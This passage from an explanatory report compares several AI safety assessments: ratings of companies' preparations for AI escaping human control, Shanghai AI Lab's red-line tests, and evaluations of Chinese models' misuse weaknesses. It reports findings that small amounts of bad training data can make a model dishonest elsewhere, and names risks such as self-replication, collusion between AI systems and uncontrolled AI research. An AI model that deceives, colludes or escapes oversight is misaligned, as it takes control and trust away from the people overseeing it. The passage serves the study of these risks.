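The two assessments reached similar conclusions about loss of control. Companies did worst in the institute's existential safety category, which includes preparation for AI that escapes human control, and most received a D or below. Reviewers gave companies credit for research into models' internal workings and for monitoring models' written reasoning, but thought these measures inadequate for a sufficiently capable system. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safety in loss of control had stagnated while safeguards against misuse were improving. The institute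 judged companies' preparations and Concordia AI tested models, so their agreement is more informative than similar scores from two similar benchmarks.

Shanghai AI Lab assesses whether a model has crossed a fixed line, rather than whether it is riskier than other models. In its 2025 tests, every recent frontier model it evaluated was in the green zone, where routine deployment and monitoring are enough, or in the yellow zone above it. These results are compatible with the 50% rise in Concordia AI's highest loss-of-control index, because a model can be the riskiest so far and still be below the red line.

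The lab's seven areas also include risks that Concordia AI's first edition did not score as domains, such as persuasion, self-replication, collusion between AI systems, and AI research that proceeds without human control. The lab's later work on strategic deception found that training data with only 1–5% bad examples could make a model dishonest in unrelated subjects. An honesty test of the original model would miss that change. The lab also studied agents whose behaviour can get worse as they add to their own memory and tools, a change that a test of a newly released model would also miss.

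Concordia AI helped write the framework behind these tests, so the lab is not a fully independent check on Concordia AI's view of which risks matter. The lab's tests can still show whether particular models behave dangerously.

The American evaluation is the most direct evidence against a general claim of parity, but it covered only one Chinese developer, so it could not show whether Qwen or MiniMax had the same weaknesses. Its comparison with selected American models also provides little evidence about Grok. The evaluation's sponsor has a stake in the competition between the two countries. However, CAICT's security results support a similar conclusion, since the coding models it found easy to misuse came from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI. CAICT is affiliated with the Chinese state and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of Chinese models, so the American finding about DeepSeek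 is harder to dismiss as politically motivated.
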